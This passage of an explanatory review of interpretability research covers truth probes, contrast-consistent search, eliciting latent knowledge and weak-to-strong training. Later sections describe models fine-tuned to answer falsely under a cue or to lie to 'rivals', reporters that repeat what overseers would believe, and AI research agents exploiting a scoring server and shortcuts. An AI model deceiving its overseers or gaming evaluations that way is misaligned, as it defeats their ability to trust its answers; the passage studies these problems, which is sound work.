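All four accuracies on the real tags are nearly the same, so accuracy alone would suggest that ELMo's training made almost no difference. The more powerful probe in the second row gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the random one. A probe on ELMo's second layer is slightly less accurate on the real tags than one on the first, but it gets less help from memorising words, so the second layer may well represent parts of speech better.

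Hewitt and Liang also found that the probe with a hidden layer often mistakenly tagged names such as "Environmental Systems" as plural proper nouns, while the linear probe did so much less. They suspect that the more powerful probe detected the plural ending and the proper noun separately and combined them into a category itself. If so, the model may not have had that category.

Selectivity, the gap between a probe's scores on real and random tags, can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through a prompt, and it scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it would be the least selective probe in the study, which contradicts the study's other tests. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a representation contains no information about a random task. Although the tags are random, each word always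 has the same one, so a representation that identifies the word already supplies most of what the probe needs.

More recent controls test whether a probe relies on a particular proxy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a chain of written reasoning will let a model answer correctly. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To check for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other.

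The same control could test for any recorded proxy, even for a category that people cannot see. With hand X-rays, researchers could shuffle the recorded sex among patients of the same age at the same hospital. A probe that relied only on age and hospital would do equally well on the shuffled labels.

### Whose truth does a truth probe find?

Truth is a good test case because an overseer would like to read it from a model even when people don't know the answer. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four simple kinds of probe on factual statements. For statements about animals, all four reached an AUROC of 1.0 on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. On the same network with random weights, the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58. So the probes could not have constructed the distinction themselves, whereas Hewitt and Liang's probe could recover most parts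 of speech from an untrained network.

Bao and colleagues then trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. "Paris is in France" differs from "Paris is in Japan" in more than truth, because "Paris" and "France" also appear together more often. A probe that detected this association would do well on affirmative statements but have an AUROC below 0.5 on negated ones, since "Paris is not in Japan" is true. Counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, they found that the probes failed on all six topics for the weakest of eight models and succeeded on all six for the strongest. The threshold is lenient, but the results suggest that the weaker models lack a single direction for truth.

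Even in the strongest model, the direction may not represent truth. Language models learn by imitating human writing, so Bao and colleagues think their probes are likely to capture the overlap between fact and widely accepted belief. The true statements in their datasets are also ones that people accept, so a probe for "most informed people would agree" would get the same scores. Bao and colleagues also leave open whether the models use the direction when producing answers.

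Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object more generally that labels record what people know, so a probe fitted to them need not reflect what the model has learned. A person can check a map and label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as false. But if the model never encountered Bissau in training, it has nothing to represent as false, and fitting the probe to that label trains it on geography rather than on what the model has learned. A score of 0.5 is similarly ambiguous, because the model may be uncertain about the statement or the probe may be poor.

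They criticise two other common assumptions. One is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single direction, which leaves no place for statements the model knows nothing about. The other is that the information sits at the last word. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" becomes true or false only at "Latvia", and if the sentence continues after that word, the signal may have faded by the end.

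Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore wrote a third class of statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They tested 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. The usual true-or-false probes often classified the invented statements confidently as true or false, even with a rule that let them abstain. A new method uses every word and fits separate directions for "true", "false" and "neither". It did better on the datasets used for training and transferred better to the others. Its "true" and "false" directions were far from exact opposites.

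The researchers also pushed the models' representations along each direction and measured how much more this affected the correct answer than a random one. The standardised effect was 0.44 for the new method, 0.41 for an older probe and 0.16 for the difference between the average true and false representations. The older probe's direction influenced the output almost as much as the new method's, although it classified statements from new datasets poorly. A direction that changes the output may therefore still be mislabelled.

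The new method only partly answers the objection about human labels. The labels "true" and "false" still come from databases that people compiled, so the Bissau problem remains for every real city a model has never encountered. The invented names are a sensible substitute for unknown facts, but they may also look odd, so a probe that seems to detect ignorance might only be detecting strange spellings. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their substitutes need further validation.

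Role-play is one way to separate truth from at least one kind of belief. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin, mainly with the model Llama 3.3 70B. For each character, another language model wrote false statements that the character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. A probe told the two sets apart with 95.2% accuracy, and its direction was almost perpendicular to that of a separate truth probe (cosine −0.003).

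The cosine is limited evidence that the two probes detect different properties. With thousands of dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular, and two probes could detect the same property in different parts of a representation that stores it more than once. The truth probe's scores show more convincingly that it was not detecting what the character would endorse. They averaged −1.10 for falsehoods the character would have believed and −0.97 for those the character would have rejected, compared with +0.41 for statements that were accepted then and are still considered true.

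The probe could still have been detecting what people endorse today, because "true" in this study means true by modern consensus. Sturgeon and colleagues add that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. One result does connect the probe to the model's behaviour. When the researchers challenged false claims that the model had made while playing a character, the model stood by about 7% of those with low truth scores and 27% of those with high ones. This comparison doesn't depend on the labels of the individual claims, though the correlation was only 0.21.

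### Doing without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) introduced *contrast-consistent search*, a method meant to find truth without labels. It relies on a logical property of truth, that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and assumes that few other features in a language model share this property.

The method starts with a yes-or-no question $q$ and writes it out with both answers. "Are cats mammals?" becomes $x^{+}$, which ends in "Yes", and $x^{-}$, which ends in "No". The two texts form a *contrast pair*. Researchers take the model's representations of all the "Yes" texts, subtract their average and divide by their standard deviation, then do the same for the "No" texts. This stops the probe from simply detecting the last word. They then fit a linear probe $p$ that minimises

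$$\sum_i \Big(\big[p(x_i^{+}) - (1 - p(x_i^{-}))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^{+}),\, p(x_i^{-})\}^2\Big).$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second rewards confidence, because without it a probe that always answered 0.5 would have zero loss. To answer a question, the researchers average $p(x^{+})$ and $1 - p(x^{-})$ and treat a result above 0.5 as "yes". A probe with every answer reversed can have the same loss, so they still need outside information to decide whether a high output means "true" or "false".

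Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out truth. Let $h(q)$ be any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by

$$p(x^{+}) = h(q), \qquad p(x^{-}) = 1 - h(q).$$

The first term is then $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = 0$. The second is $\min\{h, 1 - h\}^2$, which is also zero because either $h$ or $1 - h$ is zero. The probe therefore has zero loss and answers "yes" to exactly the questions with an even number of letters. This is possible because the loss only relates the two answers to the same question and does not constrain which questions get a "yes".

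The proof shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to compute an arbitrary $h$ from a real model's representations, and training may never find a probe that does. The method could still find truth in practice if truth were the most prominent feature, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see what it finds.

"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" first tests probes on film reviews, where the task is to say whether a review is positive. Each prompt had either "Banana" or "Shed" added at the end, chosen at random. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, the probes' accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance. Many of the probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly, and whether a probe did so depended only on the random numbers from which its training started.

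In a second, more realistic experiment, each prompt said what someone called Alice thought of the review, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the content of the review. In a third, the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers whenever a text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism, but it didn't include her opinion on the case in question. Almost half of the probes gave her wrong answer on new company texts while doing well on other topics. Two simpler unsupervised methods, however, mostly gave the correct topic in this experiment.

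Even the description "Alice's opinion" goes beyond the evidence. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, in the second experiment, the probe might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matches the one earlier in the prompt. Detecting that match would produce the same answers without any representation of what Alice thinks.

Burns suggested that a model contains only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many groups and individuals believe, and each set of beliefs would be about as consistent as the truth. The answer depends on how many such features models have, which these experiments did not measure.

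The loss also conflicts with Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's argument about ignorance. If a model has no information about a city, the appropriate probabilities might be 0.5 for both answers, but these add 0.25 to the loss, while a confident guess adds nothing. The method therefore pushes the probe to favor one answer even when the model has no basis for choosing.

The evidence supports the contrast pairs more than the loss. Farquhar and colleagues cite an analysis by Emmons, which found that a standard method for finding the direction of greatest variation, applied to the differences within pairs, was about 97–98% as effective as the consistency loss, even though it makes no use of consistency. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the two methods gave the same answers more often than their accuracies would predict, and think contrast pairs may remain useful for interpretability. *Cluster-norm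 for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) keeps the pairs but normalises within clusters of similar texts to remove other prominent features. Its stated limitation is that the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge either.

### What a failed probe shows

A probe's failure is even harder to interpret than its success, as a study of chess shows. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They trained probes on four of the network's 18 layers, using positions that experts had labelled with six human concepts, such as knight outposts and control of the centre. Accuracy reached about 85% for the clearest concepts in the early layers, but had usually fallen to between 50% and 65% by layer 15. They conclude that the early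 layers represent chess as people do and that the deeper ones drift towards "alien" representations.

They also built a set of 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, so memorised openings are useless. Experts labelled 40 positions for each concept. The table gives the accuracy of the best kind of probe, a sparse linear probe based on the method Schut and colleagues used for AlphaZero.

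| Concept | Trained and tested on standard chess | Trained on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 74.2% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 68.7% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 74.6% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
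| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 76.5% |

Lomasov and colleagues' abstract reports a 10–20% drop in probe scores on Chess960, but the published scores fell by between 1 and 12 percentage points across all three kinds of probe. They infer that the network relies on memorised patterns, which is plausible because it plays Chess960 far worse than standard chess. But different experts labelled the two sets of positions and may have applied the concepts differently. The samples are also small. A score based on 80 positions, half of them with the concept, would have a standard error of about five percentage points.

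Some of the low scores come from too little data. For the f, g and h pawns, a probe trained on standard chess was right on 75.8% of the Chess960 positions, but one trained on Chess960 itself was right on only 68.7%. The network's representations of these positions must contain information that the second probe did not pick up. That probe had only about 32 examples of the concept to train on in each round, though each representation has 1,024 numbers.

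A low score could also mean that the network stores the concept in a form that no linear probe can detect. Lomasov and colleagues tried a small non-linear network that received the whole sequence of representations in a layer. It scored 57–67% on standard chess, worse than the linear probes. But the non-linear probe could in principle have reproduced the linear ones by ignoring every position in the sequence except the one they used. Its lower score must therefore reflect a difficulty in fitting it, and is little evidence of how the network stores the concepts.

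*Refit the Probe* (2026) gives a more informative comparison, using small networks trained on formal tasks. In one set of networks, a non-linear probe matched or slightly beat the linear one, so the non-linear probe could clearly learn. In another set, the linear probe scored 0.560 and 0.572 in two layers, while the non-linear probe scored only 0.525 and 0.517. These lower scores make a hidden non-linear code less likely in the second set, though a different probe might still find one.

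The probe may also be reading from the wrong place or in the wrong format. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a truth probe on plain sentences and then applied it to sentences inside a chat. Its AUROC for ranking true statements above false ones was still 0.92 in a deep layer of Llama 3.3 70B, but fell to chance in some middle layers. The chess network might likewise store a concept at a square's place in the sequence rather than at the place the linear probes read.

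The results for the chess network's deep layers also have a more ordinary possible explanation than alien concepts. The early layers are close to the written description of the board, so a probe could work out much of the answer itself. The later layers prepare a choice of move and may discard information no longer needed for that choice. The study reports no control task. An untrained copy of the network would have been a useful comparison, because if its early layers also scored 80% or more, the trained network's early scores would be little evidence of whether it shares human concepts.

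A probe trained on human labels can't find an unfamiliar category, because it is trained to detect only the categories people have labelled. Evidence for an unfamiliar category has to come from a search that starts with the model's own behaviour, as in Schut and colleagues' work on AlphaZero.

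## Does training on cases people can judge settle the cases they cannot?

Suppose a model sorts 1,000 cases, and people can judge 900 of them correctly but not the other 100. Developers use the 900 to train a *reporter*, a component that reads the model's representation of a case and answers a yes-or-no question about it. Two reporters could both get all 900 right and still give opposite answers on every one of the remaining 100. Exactly one of them is right about each of those cases, but both have the same score on the human labels, so developers can't use the scores to decide which to trust. Adding another 9,000 cases that people can judge wouldn't help if both reporters are right about those as well.

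Asking people to guess on the hard cases would make the problem worse. If the first reporter gives what the model represents, which happens to be correct, and the second gives what a person would conclude, the second would match people's labels on all 1,000 cases and the first on only 900.

There are $2^{100}$ ways to answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and all of them are compatible with a perfect score on the 900. The training method and the kinds of function that the network learns most easily determine which one it ends up with. In practice these factors may favour the correct reporter, but developers would need a reason to count on it.

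### A diamond in a vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's defences. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the system looks for actions whose footage they would rate highly. Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage.

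Some sequences of actions might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look perfect. But the predictor could hardly predict such footage correctly without representing the tampering in some form. This is the *latent knowledge* in the title, information the model has but doesn't output. Eliciting it means training a reporter to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The obvious method is to train the reporter on simple scenarios that people fully understand and hope it also answers correctly in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already represents what is happening, and the easiest way for the reporter to answer may be to translate that representation into human terms.

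To show how the method could fail, they suppose that the predictor and the person each reason with a network of variables, with arrows showing which variables depend on which. The predictor might have a variable for each point in space, recording what is there. The person might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". A *direct translator* computes the person's variables from the predictor's. It searches the points in space for the diamond and reports which of the person's values matches its location. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted footage, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

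In simple scenarios people draw the right conclusions, so the two reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator, give the same answers. When a thief fakes the footage well enough to fool people, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

When training rewards agreement with people's labels, labelling errors favour the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose people misjudge nine of the 900 cases, always for the same predictable reason. The human simulator reproduces those mistakes and matches all 900 labels, while the direct translator gives the correct answers and matches 891. Similarly, models trained on ImageNet's labels often repeated the labellers' mistakes about ferrets.

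One remedy is to get correct labels for some harder cases. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. Training on the operator's label would penalize a reporter that imitates this observer. MacDiarmid and colleagues were in the operator's position when they tested a probe on a model, because researchers in their own field had planted the model's hidden cue.

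The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a far more thorough person, who checks for all 100 flaws. It fits the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does. But it would miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no person knows, and no operator could have staged that attack for the training set.

### When the model's variables don't match human ones

Finding the diamond among points in space is an easy case of translation. Christiano and colleagues also consider a person who thinks about solid objects and an AI that represents the world as atoms, or an AI that predicts social trends from principles that don't mention individuals' beliefs. They worry most about mismatches in which the model's variables are neither finer nor coarser versions of human ones, and people might not recognise them as concepts at all.

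A second remedy tries to favour the direct translator even when it is hard to find. Developers could add a penalty for complexity to the training objective, so that training minimises

$$L(r) + \lambda\, C(r),$$

where $L(r)$ measures how often reporter $r$ disagrees with the labels, $C(r)$ measures its complexity and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. If two reporters fit the labels equally well, the simpler one wins. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator only has to locate a few human concepts among the predictor's variables, so one might expect the translator to be simpler.

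This expectation fails if the predictor is large enough. Suppose the human simulator needs a million parameters, whatever the predictor is like, because its size depends only on how people reason. The direct translator might need 100,000 parameters for a predictor that represents solid objects, but ten million for one that represents atoms, because it would have to define "person" or "diamond" in terms of atoms. In the second case, the penalty would select the simulator. Christiano and colleagues concede that the atom example isn't realistic, but point out that the workings of existing networks already look complicated enough to make translation difficult.

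*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* presents penalising computation time as more promising. A direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out, whereas a human simulator has to reason through the footage again for every question. The penalty fails if the reasoning needed during training is fairly easy, and the paper leaves open whether a cleverly chosen dataset could make it hard enough.

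A single coherent scenario in which a method fails is enough to reject it. This standard is demanding, but reasonable for a method that people would rely on to control a system more capable than themselves. Finding such a scenario doesn't show that ordinary training usually produces a human simulator. Christiano put the chance that some method works in every coherent scenario at about 50%.

The direct translator is also of limited help with unfamiliar categories. Christiano and colleagues consider only plain questions about concrete things, such as whether the diamond is in the room. If a model has a category that people have no word for, even a perfect direct translator can answer only the questions people know how to ask about it.

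### An impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned part of this argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one of their examples, an AI agent learns to say whether code is correct. A human engineer labels every training example correctly, but would miss subtle faults in code designed to hide them.

Let $Y$ be the truth about a piece of code, $E$ the engineer's verdict and $D$ the agent's answer. An honest agent gives the value of $Y$ that it considers most probable, so an honest answer can still be false. In training, the agent earns a reward when $D$ matches $E$. The theorem has four main assumptions:

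- The reward depends only on things the developers observe, such as the agent's answers and the engineer's verdicts, and on nothing inside the agent.
- The engineer makes no mistakes in the training situations but does make some elsewhere.
- The agent and the developers share the same variables, and each question refers clearly to one of them.
- Training is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in all the training situations. As far as the developers know, it could produce any of them.

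Under these assumptions, training may produce an *evaluation simulator*, a more general term for a human simulator, which gives the answer that the evaluator would consider true. The proof compares two goals an agent might have. If $o$ is everything the agent observes about a case, the goals are

$$U_{\text{truth}} = 1 \ \text{ if } \ D = \arg\max_y P(Y = y \mid o), \qquad U_{\text{eval}} = 1 \ \text{ if } \ D = E,$$

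and each is 0 otherwise. The proof then goes as follows.

1. The engineer is always right in training, so the most probable truth and the most probable verdict are the same in every training situation. The same answers are therefore optimal for both goals.
2. Take an agent that is optimal for $U_{\text{eval}}$ in every possible situation. By step 1, it is also optimal for $U_{\text{truth}}$ in all the training situations.
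3. Training is indifferent between optimal agents, so it may produce this one.
4. Outside training, there is a situation in which the engineer is wrong. There the agent gives the engineer's answer, although its own model of the world favours a different one.

A companion theorem covers labelling errors. If the agent can predict the engineer's mistakes from what it observes, so that the most probable verdict sometimes differs from the most probable truth, then every optimal agent is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes don't have this effect, because if the engineer mislabels one piece of code in 20 at random, the most probable verdict is still the correct one. In the earlier example, both reporters would lose nine marks if the engineer made nine random mistakes among the 900 cases.

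The proof is short because most of the result follows from the assumption of indifference. The abstract's claim that no training strategy based only on behaviour can guarantee an honest agent is slightly broader than the theorem. A training algorithm that uses only behaviour can still favour one of two equally good agents, for example because it tends to learn simpler functions first. But Friedl and colleagues define indifference by what the developers know, so the theorem would still apply to an algorithm with a helpful tendency unless the developers had grounds for believing in that tendency. The theorem shows only that a bad outcome is possible, not how often training goes wrong.

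Its largest gap is that it does not cover methods that inspect the agent's internals. If developers could tell from a representation whether an answer came from the agent's estimate of $Y$ or its estimate of $E$, they could reward answers that came from the estimate of $Y$. Friedl and colleagues mention feedback from interpretability methods as future work. Such a method would still have to identify which representation stands for $Y$, and if it learned this from the same 900 labels, the same problem of choosing between two reporters would arise.

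They also set aside mismatched variables, which correspond to nothing in one's own model of the world. They ask what it would mean to answer honestly about such a variable, but offer no answer. The theorem therefore concerns the easier version of the problem, in which a correct translation is simple and the only difficulty is getting the agent to give it.

### Students of a weaker teacher

Experiments can show what training tends to do when the labels leave the choice open or contain mistakes. In 2023, Burns and colleagues proposed letting a weak model play the part of the human. They trained a strong model only on a weak model's answers and then tested it against the correct ones. As *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts, a model at the level of GPT-4 that learned only from one at the level of GPT-2 did not merely imitate its teacher. It recovered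 a substantial part of the difference between them. Researchers measure this by the *performance gap recovered*,

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}},$$

where the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 0.5.

A student that outperforms its teacher does not imitate the teacher perfectly. In theoretical work summarised in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), Lang and colleagues explain this by assuming that the student cannot fit the teacher's mistakes. Other explanations rely on stopping training before the student learns those mistakes. Both kinds of explanation are consistent with the second theorem of Friedl and colleagues, in which an agent copies whatever mistakes it can predict. They also make the result less reassuring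 for human oversight, because a very capable student might predict people's mistakes well.

*Trust Functions* (2026) reports that models trained on a weak teacher's flawed labels still perform worse than models trained on correct ones. Labels that are wrong but confident are especially harmful when the new cases differ from the training cases, as the 100 cases people cannot judge probably would.

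*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a recent paper by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, compares the results of human researchers and AI agents doing the same research. The task was to judge which of two chat answers was better, using a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, then worked for five days and reached 0.97. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, used contrast-consistent search to look for a truth direction in the student and gave more weight to the teacher's labels when they agreed with that direction.

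The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 with access to feedback that nobody could provide for cases people cannot judge. They could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the correct answers. They never saw those answers, but they could keep whatever scored well. The agents also found shortcuts. On a set of mathematics problems, for example, they noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct, which makes the weak teacher unnecessary.

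Wen and colleagues tested how well the discovered methods carried over to other tasks. The best method also worked on mathematics and code, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. When they tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They attribute this to how they extracted the model's preferences rather than to the method. Still, a developer who needs a method for the 100 hard cases would have to choose it by its performance on other cases, and these results suggest that this choice can easily go wrong.

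### Describing a better evaluator

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to influence what a model learns from flawed feedback. In ordinary training, a human simulator learns to satisfy one kind of evaluator. Their method instead attaches a description of the evaluator to each training example, so that the model learns how the rewarded answer changes with the evaluator. When people use the model, they describe an evaluator who is better than any in training. If the model can work out what this ideal evaluator would reward, simulating the evaluator might produce the correct answer.

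In one experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a small Llama model on political articles written from four slanted viewpoints, each labelled with its viewpoint. They then asked it for articles under the label "UNBIASED", which had not appeared in training. An AI grader rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. The original model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented about half of the drop. Because a closely related AI model had written the training articles, the researchers treat the figures as a sign only of the effect's direction.

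In another experiment, the model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. The reward for agreeing with a wrong answer was the evaluator's suggestibility, $s$, and the reward for correctly rejecting it was 1. During training, $s$ ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. When the researchers described an evaluator with no suggestibility ($s = 0$), the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions. But the results varied widely, and the method failed in three of nine training runs.

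The addition experiment is an easier test than it may seem. Whenever $s$ was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earned more than accepting it, so training already included evaluators who rewarded the truth. The model had to extend a pattern from moderately strict evaluators to a completely strict one. Training could not include similar examples of an evaluator who knows things that no person knows. A model might then take "an ideal evaluator" to mean an unusually careful person, and this reading would give the same answers as the intended one on everything people had been able to check.

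### Probes on models that answer wrongly

Researchers have tested methods that inspect a model's internals on models they deliberately trained to give false answers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition questions, for example, a model given "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it accepts 69 as the sum of 34 and 25 instead of 59.

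The researchers trained linear probes on the models' representations of the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. They measured an addition's difficulty by the smaller of its two numbers, with larger values counting as harder. This setup imitates an overseer's position because the test questions are harder than the training questions and the model's output on them is false.

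The best probes reached an average AUROC of 0.79. A probe that followed Bob's answers would have reached 0.53, and one trained on correct labels for Alice's hard questions reached 0.87. The best method recovered 75% of the gap between those two scores, by the same kind of calculation as the PGR. Without the increase in difficulty, it recovered 89%. The share recovered on hard questions varied a good deal, for example from 40% for science questions to 92% for judging the sentiment of reviews. It was negative for questions about capitals and authors, but the gap there was so small that the calculation is unreliable.

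Adding the hard questions without labels did not help. With contrast-consistent search, probes recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions. Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that needs no examples of false answers. It learns what the probes' outputs usually look like on Alice's easy questions and flags unusual patterns. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, but it doesn't supply the right answer.

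These results are encouraging, but they come from models whose fine-tuning rewarded correct answers in Alice's prompts. That training pushed the models to represent the truth in a form they could use to answer those prompts. Developers could not reward correct answers in cases that nobody can judge.

The results also depend on the layer. Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the correct answer whatever the model's output was, but probes in later layers sometimes tracked the output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best one on the kind of question used for training. An overseer could apply this rule without labels for the hard questions, but some of the evidence for it came from experiments in which the researchers had those labels.

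### A secret for allies and rivals

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates the same ambiguity in a simpler game. The prompt gives a language model the value of a flag, either 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with a letter, and the code that links letters to values changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by detecting which letter comes next.

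With an ally, the true value and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so a probe fitted only on ally trials receives the same labels whether it is meant to detect the truth or the required answer. With a rival, the two are always opposite, so if the probe's AUROC on rival trials is $A$ as a detector of truth, it is $1 - A$ as a detector of the required answer.

Jayabahu trained the model Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals on every trial tested. In its final layer, probes fitted only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth. Probes fitted on labelled trials of both kinds reached 1.000 on the same representations, so the true value was still readable. The ally-only probes had in effect become nearly perfect detectors of the required answer. Someone who took them for truth probes might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide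 or discard the true value.

Another comparison closely resembles the example of the 900 and the 100. Jayabahu gave a Llama model various instructions to deceive rivals, without further training. For one instruction, he compared two probes, one fitted on ally trials under that instruction and the other on ally trials under a different instruction. Both classified every new ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. Someone with labels only for the ally trials could not have chosen between them on that evidence.

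The remedy in this study was to label some of the lies. An experimenter who sets the flag can do this, but an overseer may not yet have caught the model in a lie, and so may have none to label. The probes fitted on both kinds of trial also had about twice as many examples as the ally-only probes, and Jayabahu did not compare the two using equal numbers of examples.

Since the prompt states the value, a probe could also be detecting a value copied from the prompt rather than one the model worked out. In another version, the model had to infer the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. In one Gemma model, the probe scored at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. However, no model in this version reliably deceived rivals.

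The two probe studies agree more than you would expect from their headline figures. In the secret-flag game, too, probes trained only on ally trials often identified the true value perfectly in earlier layers and reversed only in later ones, so the rule for choosing an early layer might have worked there as well. But its success would depend on how these models process information, and people could not have predicted the reversal from the final-layer probe's perfect accuracy on ally trials.

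### Which of these cases can people really not judge?

All of these experiments simulate cases that people cannot judge. Mallen and colleagues explain that if human experts really struggled with the questions, the researchers would have no ground truth for scoring the probes.

| Study | Cases that play the part of the unjudgeable ones | Where the right answers came from |
|---|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues | Harder sums, lesser-known cities and other hard questions | Arithmetic, databases and existing labels |
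| Wen and colleagues | Chat, mathematics and code judgements that a small model often gets wrong | Labels withheld from the AI agents |
| Harris and colleagues | Slanted articles and wrong one-digit sums | An AI grader and arithmetic |
| Jayabahu | Trials with a rival | The experimenter set the value |

Simulation is a fair way to study the training process itself. A training algorithm receives only the labels it is given, so training works the same way whether the other labels are missing because nobody knows them or because a researcher withheld them. And in the weak-to-strong experiments, the small model really cannot judge many of the questions on which it supervises the larger one.

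The cases people cannot judge may differ in kind from those they can. Large sums are much like small ones, and language models learned about both from human writing, so it isn't very surprising that a probe fitted on small sums also works on large ones. A category that no person can apply might be represented quite differently from any category people can label. Success on harder arithmetic is weak evidence about whether a probe would work for such a category.

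A more realistic test would use cases that people cannot judge but that an independent record can settle. None of these studies did this. For example, researchers could train a reporter on scans in which radiologists can see a tumour or rule one out, then use diagnoses made months later to score it on scans that looked normal or unclear at the time. This would show whether the reporter is also accurate on scans that radiologists cannot judge, at least for tumours of that kind. The same test would not be possible for the pattern behind AlphaGo's 37th move, because no record lists the positions in which that pattern occurs.

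## Who can name a category that was found without labels?

People, a second language model and the model itself can each propose a name for a category, but none of them is reliable when people would not recognise it. Methods that find categories without labels produce only numbered groups or directions, so naming them is a separate step.

### Finding categories without a list

One such method is *clustering*, which groups inputs whose representations lie close together. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, applied it to BERT, an early language model that gives each word in a sentence a representation that depends on the words around it. They took about 210,000 word occurrences from news articles, leaving out grammatical words such as "the". Each occurrence began as a cluster of its own. Software then repeatedly merged two clusters $A$ and $B$,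 choosing the pair with the smallest value of

$$\frac{n_A n_B}{n_A + n_B}\,\|\mu_A - \mu_B\|^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of occurrences in a cluster and $\mu$ is their average representation. This is the amount by which the merger increases the total squared distance between the occurrences and the averages of their clusters.

Dalvi and colleagues used 1,000 clusters. Two standard methods of choosing the number had given unreliable results, so they chose one that left few clusters with more than 1,000 occurrences or fewer than five different words. Another number would have given coarser or finer categories, so the boundaries depend on the researchers' choice as well as on BERT.

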